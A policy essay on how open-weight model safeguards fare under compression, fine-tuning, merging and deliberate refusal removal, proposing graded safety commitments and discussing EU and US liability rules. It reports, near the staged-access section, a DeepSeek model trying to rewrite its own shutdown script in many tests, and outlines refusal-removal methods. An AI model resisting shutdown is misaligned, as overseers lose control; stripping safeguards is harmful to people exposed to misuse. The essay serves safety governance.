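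A defence helps here only if the developer can apply it before release. Hossain and colleagues distinguish defences built into the model beforehand from those that act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. The last two kinds need the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning, which the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce. Casper and colleagues report that the post-training defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when outside teams attack them.

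Safeguards that survive modification achieve less if an attacker can simply download another model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek published a release policy on 3 December 2026 under which it will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best downloadable one goes through standard procedures. A model that matches or beats it needs further risk analysis, mitigation and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must also document a safety margin before publishing the weights.

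That comparison matters only for people who choose a model based on what it will let them do. The existence of a less safe model elsewhere does not protect a clinic that fine-tunes a model to summarise its notes. The availability of other models is therefore no reason to promise less protection against accidents.

The more severe the potential harm, the less failure anyone can tolerate. A deployer can notice when a compressed model gives a few more rude answers and switch to another version. But if one person retrains a model to help with biological weapons and shares the result, it hardly matters that most other attempts to retrain it failed.

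### Where the questions conflict

Suppose 1,000 firms fine-tune a model for ordinary work, and a defence cuts the share that end up with badly weakened refusals from 20% to 5%. That spares 150 firms. Suppose also that 1,000 people want to misuse the model and the defence stops 150 of them, but 90% of those switch to a different model, so only 15 give up. On these invented numbers, the developer should focus on preventing accidental weakening if each misuse does as much harm as one weakened assistant. But if each misuse does 100 times as much harm, stopping 15 people is worth ten times as much as sparing 150 firms.

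The answer depends on what share of attackers would switch, which nobody knows well. A developer that uses this argument should show how its decision would change if that share were 50% or 99%.

Severity also conflicts with feasibility. A promise would be worth most for the gravest harms, but those are also the ones that capable attackers might work hardest to cause. A harm's severity is not evidence that the defence against it will survive, so severity alone can't justify the promise.

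I think the developer should therefore use the state of the defences to decide whether it can make a promise. It should use foreseeability to decide what to test first, and availability to decide how much to spend on resisting attackers. When it can't make a promise, it should use severity to decide whether it may release the model at all.

### Three grades of commitment

A **promise** states that the safeguard will hold after every modification within a defined class and budget. One counterexample breaks it, and the developer must then correct the claim.

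A **report** gives the results of stated tests, including the worst results, and doesn't cover other runs. A worse result with different data therefore doesn't make the report false.

**Assume failure** means that the developer makes no claim for the safeguard and judges the release as if the safeguard were absent, as Wallace and colleagues did for refusals in gpt-oss. This grade is the least demanding for the safeguard, but it makes a release hardest to justify and can stop it altogether. It should also be the default for any modification the specification omits, because otherwise a developer could avoid a difficult test by deleting its row.

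Each grade applies to a combination of modification and safety property. Refusals are graded "assume failure" under deliberate fine-tuning, but a developer that filtered its training data can still report how much retraining the model underwent without regaining the knowledge that was filtered out.

To justify a promise, the developer needs either a class of modifications small enough to test completely or a defence that has held against outside attackers. A report suits modifications that many people will make but whose results depend on choices the developer can't control. The developer should label the rest "assume failure", because either attackers can adjust them until they work or nobody has tested them.

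### Assigning the modifications

**Compression.** Quantization is the best candidate for a promise because it's almost certain to happen, the developer can build and test its own files, and repairing a small model that fails can take little more than an hour. The promise should cover only named files, since two 4-bit files of the same model can behave differently. For other people's formats, and for anything below 4 bits that it has tested, the developer should report results rather than make a promise. It should do the same for pruning, but only at the levels tested, because results at 10% don't predict those at 20%. Truncation should be labeled "assume failure" because modifiers can cut different layers or experts and often retrain the model afterwards. If the developer publishes its own truncated version, it can treat that file like a quantized one.

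**Ordinary fine-tuning.** This is the hardest case, whether the modifier trains all the weights or an adapter. It's very common, and the people who do it mean no harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that they may not notice the damage, because standard evaluations often miss it. Deepening refusals before release also helps, with little downside. These are reasons to make a promise, but the loss of refusals varies widely between models and datasets, and the developer can't know what data people will use. A promise about "ordinary data" would probably fail as soon as someone used a dataset that happened to weaken refusals badly.

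Ordinary fine-tuning should therefore get a report, if the developer has applied the defences that are easy to apply and tested them on datasets it didn't use to build them. It could move up to a promise if a defence held on data that outsiders chose. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers should also get a report, though there is less evidence for it. Reinforcement learning with other kinds of reward should stay at "assume failure" until someone tests it.

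**Merging and stacking.** The grade depends on what the release is combined with. A developer can sample merges between the release and its own fine-tunes and report the worst result. It can't say anything useful about merges with other people's models, because one unsafe parent can make the merged model unsafe, so those get "assume failure", as do other people's adapters. But if the developer publishes five adapters of its own and fixes their weights, there are only 31 combinations, so it can test them all and make a promise.

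**Distillation.** It's reasonable to ask a developer to report on the safety of two or three likely student models, but not to promise that every student will be safe. Even if the developer permits distillation, it doesn't control which models others start from or how they train them.

**Run-time changes and deliberate removal.** System prompts and sampling settings get a report, because deployers change them constantly and testing them takes little effort. Prefilling, steering, direct edits that suppress refusals, and any other deliberate removal of refusals get "assume failure". Thinking Machines reached the same view of its own releases, writing that "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard".

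It is harder to decide what to promise for filtered knowledge. How long a filtered model resists retraining depends heavily on the attacker's learning rate and on the test. Although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data curation as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign under modification, the developer should report its own results rather than promise resistance until testers get more consistent figures. For cases where the user supplies the missing documents in the prompt, the developer should label filtering "assume failure".

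A sequence of changes can't have a better grade than its lowest-graded step. Safety that survives each change separately may not survive them combined, so the developer has to test the sequence itself.

### A complete specification

Heron-30B is an invented chat model, and all the numbers below are illustrative. Its developer filtered material on biological weapons out of its training data. "Harmful answers" means the share of 500 listed requests that a model answers, which is 4% for the 16-bit release. Rows that use this measure count only models that keep at least 90% of the release's usefulness score. "Hazard score" means a model's accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology after testers have removed its refusals. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

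| Modification | Budget | Property | Limit | Grade | Who tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official 8-bit and 4-bit files | The two published files | Harmful answers | At most 6% | Promise | Developer, then an outside tester |
| Other 4-bit files | Two popular formats | Harmful answers | None; worst result 9% | Report | Developer; maker of each new file |
| Quantization below 4 bits | One 3-bit format | Harmful answers | None; worst result 17% | Report | Developer; maker of each new file |
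| Pruning | 10% and 20% of weights | Harmful answers | None; worst result 12% | Report | Developer; modifier |
| Truncation | Any | Harmful answers | No claim | Assume failure | Modifier |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, full or adapter | Five listed datasets, 1,000 steps, stated learning rates | Harmful answers | None; median 9%, worst 22% | Report | Developer; modifier, on its own data |
| Reinforcement learning | Maths with checkable answers, 500 steps | Harmful answers | None; worst result 7% | Report | Developer; modifier |
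| Developer's own adapters | All 31 combinations of five, at fixed weights | Harmful answers | At most 8% | Promise | Developer |
| Merging with the release's own fine-tunes | Task arithmetic, one partner, weight up to 0.5 | Harmful answers | None; worst of 60 merges 14% | Report | Developer; whoever merges |
| Other merges, other people's adapters | Any | Harmful answers | No claim | Assume failure | Whoever combines them |
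| Distillation | 50,000 answers, two listed students | Rise in the student's harmful answers | None; rises of 4 and 13 points | Report | Developer; student's developer |
| System prompts and sampling settings | 20 listed prompts, temperature from 0 to 1 | Harmful answers | None; worst result 11% | Report | Developer; deployer |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantization | Both budgets above | Harmful answers | None; worst result 26% | Report | Developer; whoever compresses |
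| Refusal removal, direct edits, prefilling, steering | Any | Hazard score | Release only if below 35% | Assume failure | Developer and an outside laboratory |
| Retraining on hazardous biology | 2,000 steps, 50 million tokens, five learning rates | Hazard score | None; worst result 44% | Report | Developer and an outside laboratory |
| Hazardous documents in the prompt | Any | Help beyond what the documents give | Release only if experts find none of importance | Assume failure | Outside experts |
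| Anything else | Any | All of the above | No claim | Assume failure | Whoever makes the change |

The 6% limit for the official files allows for chance variation. If a file answers 4% of 500 requests, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, so it could easily answer 5% of another 500 similar requests. Under a 4.5% limit, that result would break the promise even though nothing was wrong with the file.

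The 44% result for retraining is well above guessing, so a determined attacker can restore some of the missing knowledge. This needs an explanation beside the figure. Even though the row sets no limit, the developer has to weigh the result when deciding whether to release the model, and should publish the reasons for its decision.

Most rows list a second tester because the developer's result doesn't apply to somebody else's file. On its Inkling page, NVIDIA similarly asks downstream developers and deployers to run their own evaluation for each use.

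### A clause that promises nothing

Suppose the specification had instead contained this sentence: "Heron-30B's safeguards remain fully effective under all industry-standard quantization, when correctly performed."

No experiment could disprove a promise that safety will stay "fully effective" after correctly performed, industry-standard quantization, though it sounds stricter than a 6% limit on two files. "Fully effective" has no measure, and if a popular format failed, the developer could say that the format wasn't industry-standard or that whoever made the file hadn't quantized the model correctly.

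Vague safety language is common in model documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75% had safety-specific fields in their documentation, but these often held only general disclaimers, with no test procedure, observed failures or conditions under which safety gets worse. The paper calls such statements "non-operational".

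A repaired clause might read: "Each of the two files identified below answers at most 6% of the 500 requests in Annex A when tested with the prompt format, sampling settings and grader in Annex B. If anyone shows us a higher rate under those conditions, we will correct this claim within 14 days. We make no promise about other quantized files."

Anyone judging a specification can check every promise in it by trying to describe a test result that would prove the promise false.

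### Objections to hardening and to promises

Hardening a model can obstruct research and customisation. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying open weights. Cybersecurity defenders also need to fine-tune models. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. A safeguard that blocked all further training would have prevented that work.

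This is a good argument against locks, but it doesn't apply equally to every defence. Deepening refusals and filtering training data have reduced ordinary ability only slightly in tests. Filtering does make the model less useful to legitimate biosecurity researchers, who may need controlled access to an unfiltered version. A specification for a hardened model should also include a row for harmless fine-tuning, with a limit on how many extra steps it takes, so that modifiers can see how much work the hardening adds. Heron-30B has no lock, and its promises don't require one.

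Another objection is that promises create false assurance. A deployer may read "at most 6% after 4-bit quantization" and remember only "safe". Developers may also learn to pass the listed tests. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests for tampering, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

Careful wording only partly removes both dangers. Outside testers can also use requests and datasets that the developer hasn't seen, and the specification can put the "assume failure" rows first. But refusing to make promises wouldn't solve the problem, because a deployer who finds no specific claim may rely on the original model's test scores, which are even weaker evidence about a compressed or fine-tuned version.

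The opposite complaint is that narrow promises let developers avoid responsibility. Heron-30B's developer makes promises about only two files and five adapters, which cover a tiny part of what people will do with the model. A company could promise only what was easiest to test and then advertise a perfect record.

Making "assume failure" the default is the best way to stop developers from making a release easier to approve by promising less. For every modification its promises don't cover, the developer must assume the safeguard is gone, and the release must still be acceptable on that assumption. But this works only if outsiders can check the release decision. DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that it doesn't commit the company to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. Without them, outsiders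 would have to trust the company's own assessment of the margin.

### Staged access when no promise can be kept

Sometimes a developer can't promise that a safeguard will survive a modification and can't accept the model without that safeguard. The *Singapore Consensus* recognises that some models might enable acute misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards. In such cases, the developer can still offer access without publishing the weights.

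Thinking Machines describes expanding access to a model in stages. A developer can first let a limited group use the model through an API, then open the API to the public with monitoring. Hosted fine-tuning goes further by letting customers supply their own data and training methods, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights on its own machines. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists others. In November 2025, OpenAI offered fine-tuning for three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, while Anthropic offered it only for an older, smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon.

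Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than an ordinary API because a customer can train refusals away, but it also changes which promises the developer can keep. The developer can require a gentle start to training, mix in safety examples and repair the resulting model. It can also run the refusal test on every fine-tuned model before anyone uses it, and withhold those that fail. Even if it could only report results for ordinary fine-tuning of open weights, it could promise that no model on its hosted service exceeds a stated limit on that test. If someone later found a way around the test, the developer could withdraw the model.

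Safety results from a hosted service don't carry over to the weights. ChinaTechNews reports that in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters active and 40% without them. DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for its online service and for publishing weights, and tests models without the service's filters before an open release. For models that match the best downloadable ones, it also prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Testing without filters shows what people can do with the weights as downloaded, but it is a milder test than removing the model's refusals, so it can't replace the "assume failure" rows.

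Customers under staged access lose the benefits of running a model on their own machines. Solaiman and colleagues list these as privacy for sensitive data, a version that doesn't change, independence from outside services, and unrestricted fine-tuning. A hospital that can't send patient records to another company may find a hosted model useless.

A developer can also share only part of a model by keeping some layers on its own server, tying the model to approved hardware, or releasing it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues consider these possible intermediate stages but find practical problems with each. Splitting a model causes delays, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld layers. Current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

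Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a test before an open release typically won't want to restrict the training data, because it needs to see realistic misuse. Leaving the data unrestricted exposes the service to more harm, although the developer can still monitor use and shut down accounts. The test may also miss the most capable attackers, who have good reason to wait for the weights.

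Moving to the next stage should depend on evidence, and Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence would be enough. Using the "assume failure" rows as a starting point, Heron-30B's developer could commit, before opening the API, to keeping the weights closed until the hazard score without refusals falls below 35%. Some models may never meet that threshold, and the UK AI Security Institute's strategies for managing the risks of open-weight AI include keeping the weights of high-risk systems closed.

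## Dividing responsibility between developers and those who modify

Most rows of Heron-30B's specification name a second tester, but naming people doesn't oblige them to test. Any obligation would have to come from the law, the licence or the platform that hosts the file.

### Who should answer for a modified model

There are four common reasons for holding someone responsible for a risk: they could foresee it, they controlled it, they knew more about it than anyone else, or they can pay for the damage. With open-weight models, these reasons apply to different people.

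Foreseeability is often a reason to hold the developer responsible. Anyone who publishes a popular model knows that other people will compress it, fine-tune it and remove its refusals. In a 1995 case that Hacker and Holweg cite, an Ohio court accepted that failing to design a product against foreseeable misuse can be a defect, although a manufacturer isn't responsible for every misuse.

Control is a reason to assign responsibility to the modifier and the deployer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. After that, the modifier chooses the training data and the deployer decides whether to use the result.

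The developer knows how it trained the model and how deep the refusals go, while the modifier knows what is in the new data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that modifiers may weaken a safeguard without realising it, and that developers are unlikely to predict every modification.

Ability to pay is a reason to hold the developer responsible, at least when the modifier is a hobbyist. Suppose a careless fine-tune causes €2 million of damage and the modifier owns €5,000 (both figures are invented). The victims would recover 0.25% of their losses, and the threat of a lawsuit would give the modifier little reason to spend more than €5,000 on prevention. But a developer that had to pay for all the damage caused by other people's modifications might well stop publishing weights.

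Economists who study law often prefer to give a duty to the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg use this principle to argue for basic duties on developers, since one company can do what a thousand others would otherwise each have to do. The same principle gives modifiers some duties too. A developer can strengthen refusals once for everybody, but when a clinic fine-tunes a model on its own notes, only the clinic can cheaply find out how that changed the model. Dividing the tasks therefore makes more sense than looking for one responsible party.

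### Three policies and a precedent from aviation

Williams and colleagues compare three policies. Governments can regulate modifiers directly, require developers to reduce the risks from modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law (the law on compensating people for harm).

Regulating modifiers lets the authorities act against whoever created the danger and lets well-meaning modifiers know what to do. But modifiers are hard to regulate because there are so many of them. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, and some would ignore rules they didn't expect anyone to enforce.

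Regulating developers keeps the number of regulated companies small. But many measures, such as checking customers' identities and monitoring what they train, are impractical once anyone can download the weights. A company could also have a subsidiary do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid it to do itself. And if developers have to answer for every modification, they have a reason to prohibit all modification.

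Tort law doesn't require a list of dangerous changes in advance, and it applies only when someone has suffered harm. But the injured person usually has to prove that a developer or modifier was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, without knowing much about how either of them trained the model.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance. Governments that regulate developers should also require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, work out which would raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and add safeguards where feasible. Rules for modifiers should wait for evidence that modified models are causing enough harm to justify them. In 2025 verifiable cases were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it's hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

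If such rules become necessary, Williams and colleagues would apply them only to people who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way or have some other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. These people would have to register and show either that the risk hadn't risen too far or that they had dealt with it. The rules would cover someone who removes a model's refusals with a single command, but they would be difficult to enforce against an anonymous uploader in another country.

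Aviation has a working system of this kind. A company that wants to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft must first obtain a supplemental type certificate. It has to test how the change affects the whole aircraft, because a well-made part can still make the plane unsafe. Small changes need less scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign may need a completely new certificate. The principle carries over well to merged models and adapters, but the enforcement doesn't, because an aircraft can't legally fly without the right papers, whereas anyone can run a modified model without permission.

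### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act gives most of its duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", the party that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify what kind of modification turns someone else into a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale danger from the most capable models). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

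Thinking Machines' Inkling shows how high this threshold is. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time, and Hugging Face reports that it was trained on 45 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (45 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

A third of that is about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Fine-tuning Inkling on a billion tokens, which is a lot for an ordinary project, takes

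$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{20}$$

That is about 1/15,000 of the threshold. Model size cancels out of the comparison, so anyone who trains all of a model's weights reaches the threshold only by using about a third as many tokens as the developer did, which for Inkling would be 15 trillion.

Removing refusals takes far less training. Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 harmful examples in their main attacks. Assuming 500 tokens per example, one pass over them would contain 675,000 tokens, and the threshold is about 22 million times higher. Direct editing needs no training. Even Maiwald and colleagues, who restored knowledge that a developer had filtered out of a protein model, used less than 0.5% of the original training compute.

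Compute is also an unreliable guide to how much a modification improves a model's capabilities. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques applied after training improved test scores more than using five times the training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat people who modify small models differently from those who modify large ones. If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. A 27-billion-parameter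 model in the second group would reach that threshold after about 206 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

Modifiers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case they take on the full safety duties and must notify the Commission. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ training operations. Inkling's estimated total is just over that figure, not counting any training beyond the 45 trillion tokens.

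Someone who removes a model's safeguards with little compute therefore doesn't become its provider. The Commission's guidelines hold those who make large modifications responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This suggests, though the Commission doesn't say so, that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. If so, the developer of a model with systemic risk should cover refusal removal and ordinary fine-tuning in its own risk assessment. The AI Act has no equivalent duty for less capable models, so nobody may be responsible for assessing a version stripped of its safeguards.

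The threshold also seems to apply to each modifier separately. Under an earlier proposal, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past $10^{25}$ for the first time. Hacker and Holweg supported this test because it would stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up development. The Commission left this test out of the final guidelines' section on modifiers.

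### How the EU enforces its rules

The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission explains in its FAQ about them that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, though a recall wouldn't reach existing copies of open weights.

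CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects these to intensify. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. This is close to a survival requirement, but the Code sets no modification budget. Developers that don't sign have to show another way that they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's.

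If a model has no systemic risk and a genuinely open licence, its developer has to publish basic information about the model's capabilities and limitations, but doesn't have to prepare the documentation that other providers must give to companies building on their models. Someone who modifies a smaller open-weight model may therefore have no legal right to the developer's detailed test results, even though nobody is monitoring that model through an API.

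A company can also acquire duties under the Act by changing what a system is used for. If it takes a general-purpose system and uses it to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it trains nothing. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028. CERRE adds that the Act doesn't appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about a change, so a developer may never learn that its model is part of a hiring tool.

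### A test based on consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third rule but adding a second way to become a provider. Anyone who modifies a model would carry out a "consequence scan", a structured check of who the change could harm and how. If the scan showed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider no matter how little compute the change used.

In their examples, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive usually wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. Light fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data usually wouldn't count either, but fine-tuning on hate speech would. Removing refusals by changing the weights would count, and someone who distils a model would become the provider of a new one.

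This fits the evidence on safeguards much better than compute does, but the people who would run the scan have the most to gain from finding nothing, and a scan done on paper can easily miss the damage from harmless-looking data. To catch that damage, a modifier would need to measure refusals before and after the modification, which is closer to a safety test than to the "moderate burden" Hacker and Holweg have in mind.

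The definition of a substantial change could also be misused. Hacker and Holweg would excuse a modification that reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, if the improvements matter most for the system's intended purpose. A company could argue that its customer-service model has become more accurate and less biased, and that weaker refusals about weapons don't matter for answering questions about deliveries. But Hacker and Holweg also say that a substantial increase in certain risks, including biochemical risk, makes a change substantial. A regulator using their test should apply that rule even when the modification would otherwise be excused.

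### Testing the original and the modified model together

Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results to work out who caused a fault. The developer tests the original under general conditions, and the modifier tests the new version in its intended setting. If only the modified version fails, the modifier is responsible. If the original fails too, its developer is responsible. If both contributed, an injured person may be able to claim full compensation from either.

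Open-weight models are well suited to this because the original is usually available. Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary archive of original models. A developer that didn't deposit its model could face a legal presumption that the fault was there from the start, unless it could show otherwise. For an open-weight model, the archive would mainly guard against the original disappearing or someone replacing it without notice.

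The comparison needs enough test requests to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the original model answers 4% of harmful requests and the modified model answers 9% (invented figures). With 500 requests, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so the five-point rise is probably real. With 100 requests, the margin is nearly 7 points, and the same rise could be due to chance.

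A harder problem is that this method doesn't distinguish fragile safeguards from sound ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave severely harmful replies until Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless instructions, so anyone relying on a simple comparison would blame whoever did the fine-tuning. Yet deeper refusals can prevent most of this kind of loss, and Meta, as the developer, was in the best position to add them.

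Hacker and Holweg allow for this with an exception for developers that fail to warn about known limitations. A survival requirement gives that exception a definite standard. It makes little sense to blame the modifier if the modification was within a class and budget that the developer had promised the model would withstand. The modifier had fair warning to test the result, however, if the developer had published a report showing that similar fine-tuning often weakened refusals.

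### Liability and American state laws

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. A model published in July 2026 would remain under the old rules, but a substantially modified version that a company released in January 2027 could come under the new ones.

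The modifier isn't liable for defects in parts of the product that the modification didn't affect. Courts can help claimants by presuming a defect or its causal role in certain technically complex cases. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not discrimination or defamation, which Hacker and Holweg leave to national tort law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's upload may be exempt, but a company that builds it into a paid product is not.

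Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a manufacturer under the directive. This rule would be simple, but courts would have to choose between the Commission's compute threshold and a risk-based test. Under the compute threshold, almost no modifier would become a manufacturer by this route. The test in product safety law is generally whether a change creates a new hazard or increases the risk, which better suits a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

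California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law has no separate category for derivatives, so it doesn't cover ordinary modifiers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Inkling was trained with about a ninth of the threshold compute, so it wouldn't qualify.

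An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from both the original model and any "covered model derivative". Derivatives included exact copies, copies altered without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Costly fine-tuning above that threshold would have produced a new covered model with its own developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

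| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who answers for cheap refusal removal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with the guidelines | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Not the modifier; arguably the original provider, if the model has systemic risk |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Possibly the modifier, if the supply is commercial and the harm is of a covered kind |
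| SB 53 | In force | No specific rule for modifiers |
| RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No specific rule for modifiers |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The original developer, if the model was large enough |

None of these laws stops a determined person from removing refusals at home, but a rule based on a modification's purpose can apply to some of these people. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would criminalise possessing or supplying AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, regardless of how much compute the modification took.

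### What licences can and can't do

A licence is the only document that developers can attach to every official copy. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a general software licence, while Google wrote its own terms for Gemma 3.

| | Apache 2.0 | Gemma Terms of Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a derivative | A work based on the original, with changes that amount to original authorship | A modification of Gemma, a work based on it, or a model trained on its outputs to perform similarly |
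| Does a distilled student count? | Probably not | Yes, if the aim is similar performance |
| Restrictions on use | None | A list of prohibited uses, which modifiers must pass on |
| Labelling | Modified files must carry a notice of the change | Modified files must carry a notice of the change |
| Warranty and liability | Supplied "as is"; excludes most liability where the law allows | Supplied "as is"; excludes most liability where the law allows |
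| Safety testing of modified versions | Not required | Not required |

Google's definition is much broader, since a student model can count as a derivative of Gemma without containing any of its weights. But a notice that someone has changed a file doesn't show the next user whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Both licences leave that check to whoever makes or uses the new version.

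The disclaimers offer developers less protection than they seem to. People injured by a model usually haven't agreed to its licence, and the revised directive doesn't let manufacturers exclude liability to them by contract. Disclaimers mostly affect how businesses divide liability among themselves.

A developer could add its own safety terms to the licence. The European Commission accepts specific, proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses in an open-source licence, but a developer that limits commercial use or the number of users would lose its exemptions. The Commission's guidelines don't directly address a term requiring modifiers to publish a refusal test. Such a term might influence companies with legal departments, but it would do little about people who remove safeguards on purpose. Licence terms also tend to get lost or loosened as models pass from one modifier to the next, so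 the developer shouldn't rely on a licence to deliver its safety information.

### A practical division of the work

The list below goes beyond current law in several places. It assigns each task to the party that can do it most easily with the information it has.

| Role | Before passing on or using the model | When something goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Publish the specification, test questions and grader, example refusals, known failures and exact file identifiers | Correct the claim, warn users and release a repaired version if possible |
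| Modifier | Repeat the developer's tests on the final file, add tests for the new purpose, and name the parent models, data and methods | Tell the host and the developer, and label or replace the faulty version |
| Host | Require a parent model, a type of modification and a test result or "not tested" for each upload; keep versions distinct | Act on credible reports, attach warnings and preserve the record |
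| Deployer | Check that the test results belong to the file in use, then test the complete system with its prompts, adapters and filters | Stop or roll back the system, keep logs and report the fault upstream |

The developer's most useful contribution is a test that other people can run unchanged. Williams and colleagues also want developers to recommend evaluation methods, use clear version names and explain which modifications are likely to increase risk. The developer should report its failures too, since knowing that five datasets were harmless is of little use to a modifier if the developer omits a sixth that was harmful. For dangerous subjects, it can publish the method and overall score but give the questions only to vetted testers.

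The modifier's duties should grow with the likely harm. A hobbyist who compresses a chat model could cheaply run the developer's refusal test and publish the score. A company that fine-tunes a medical assistant should also test the model on both medical and non-medical questions, compare it with the original, and repair it if necessary. Hacker and Holweg would likewise simplify compliance for small firms without reducing their liability.

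If a modifier can't run even a small test, "not tested" is an acceptable label, because it is honest and deployers can see from it that they need to test the model themselves. Copying the original model's safety scores into the new model card is worse than leaving the field blank.

Hosts can make these labels standard because every uploader already has to use their forms. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's platform remains the model's provider. Hacker and Holweg would still give hosts duties like those of other online platforms, such as handling reports of harm. They point to a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act on defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. Under a similar rule, hosts would not have to test millions of files in advance.

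Safety researchers also use models without refusals, so hosts needn't ban them all. Hosts can instead label these models clearly, keep them out of general recommendations and carry the label over to compressed copies. Uploaders may lie about which model theirs was derived from, but comparing weights can catch some false claims.

Records for open-weight models could follow EU food law, which requires each business to know who supplied an ingredient and which businesses it supplied in turn. Modifiers and deployers can easily record the exact model they started from. But a developer cannot list everyone who receives a file that anyone can download anonymously, so it also needs a public address for incident reports and a warning page that every derivative's model card can link to.

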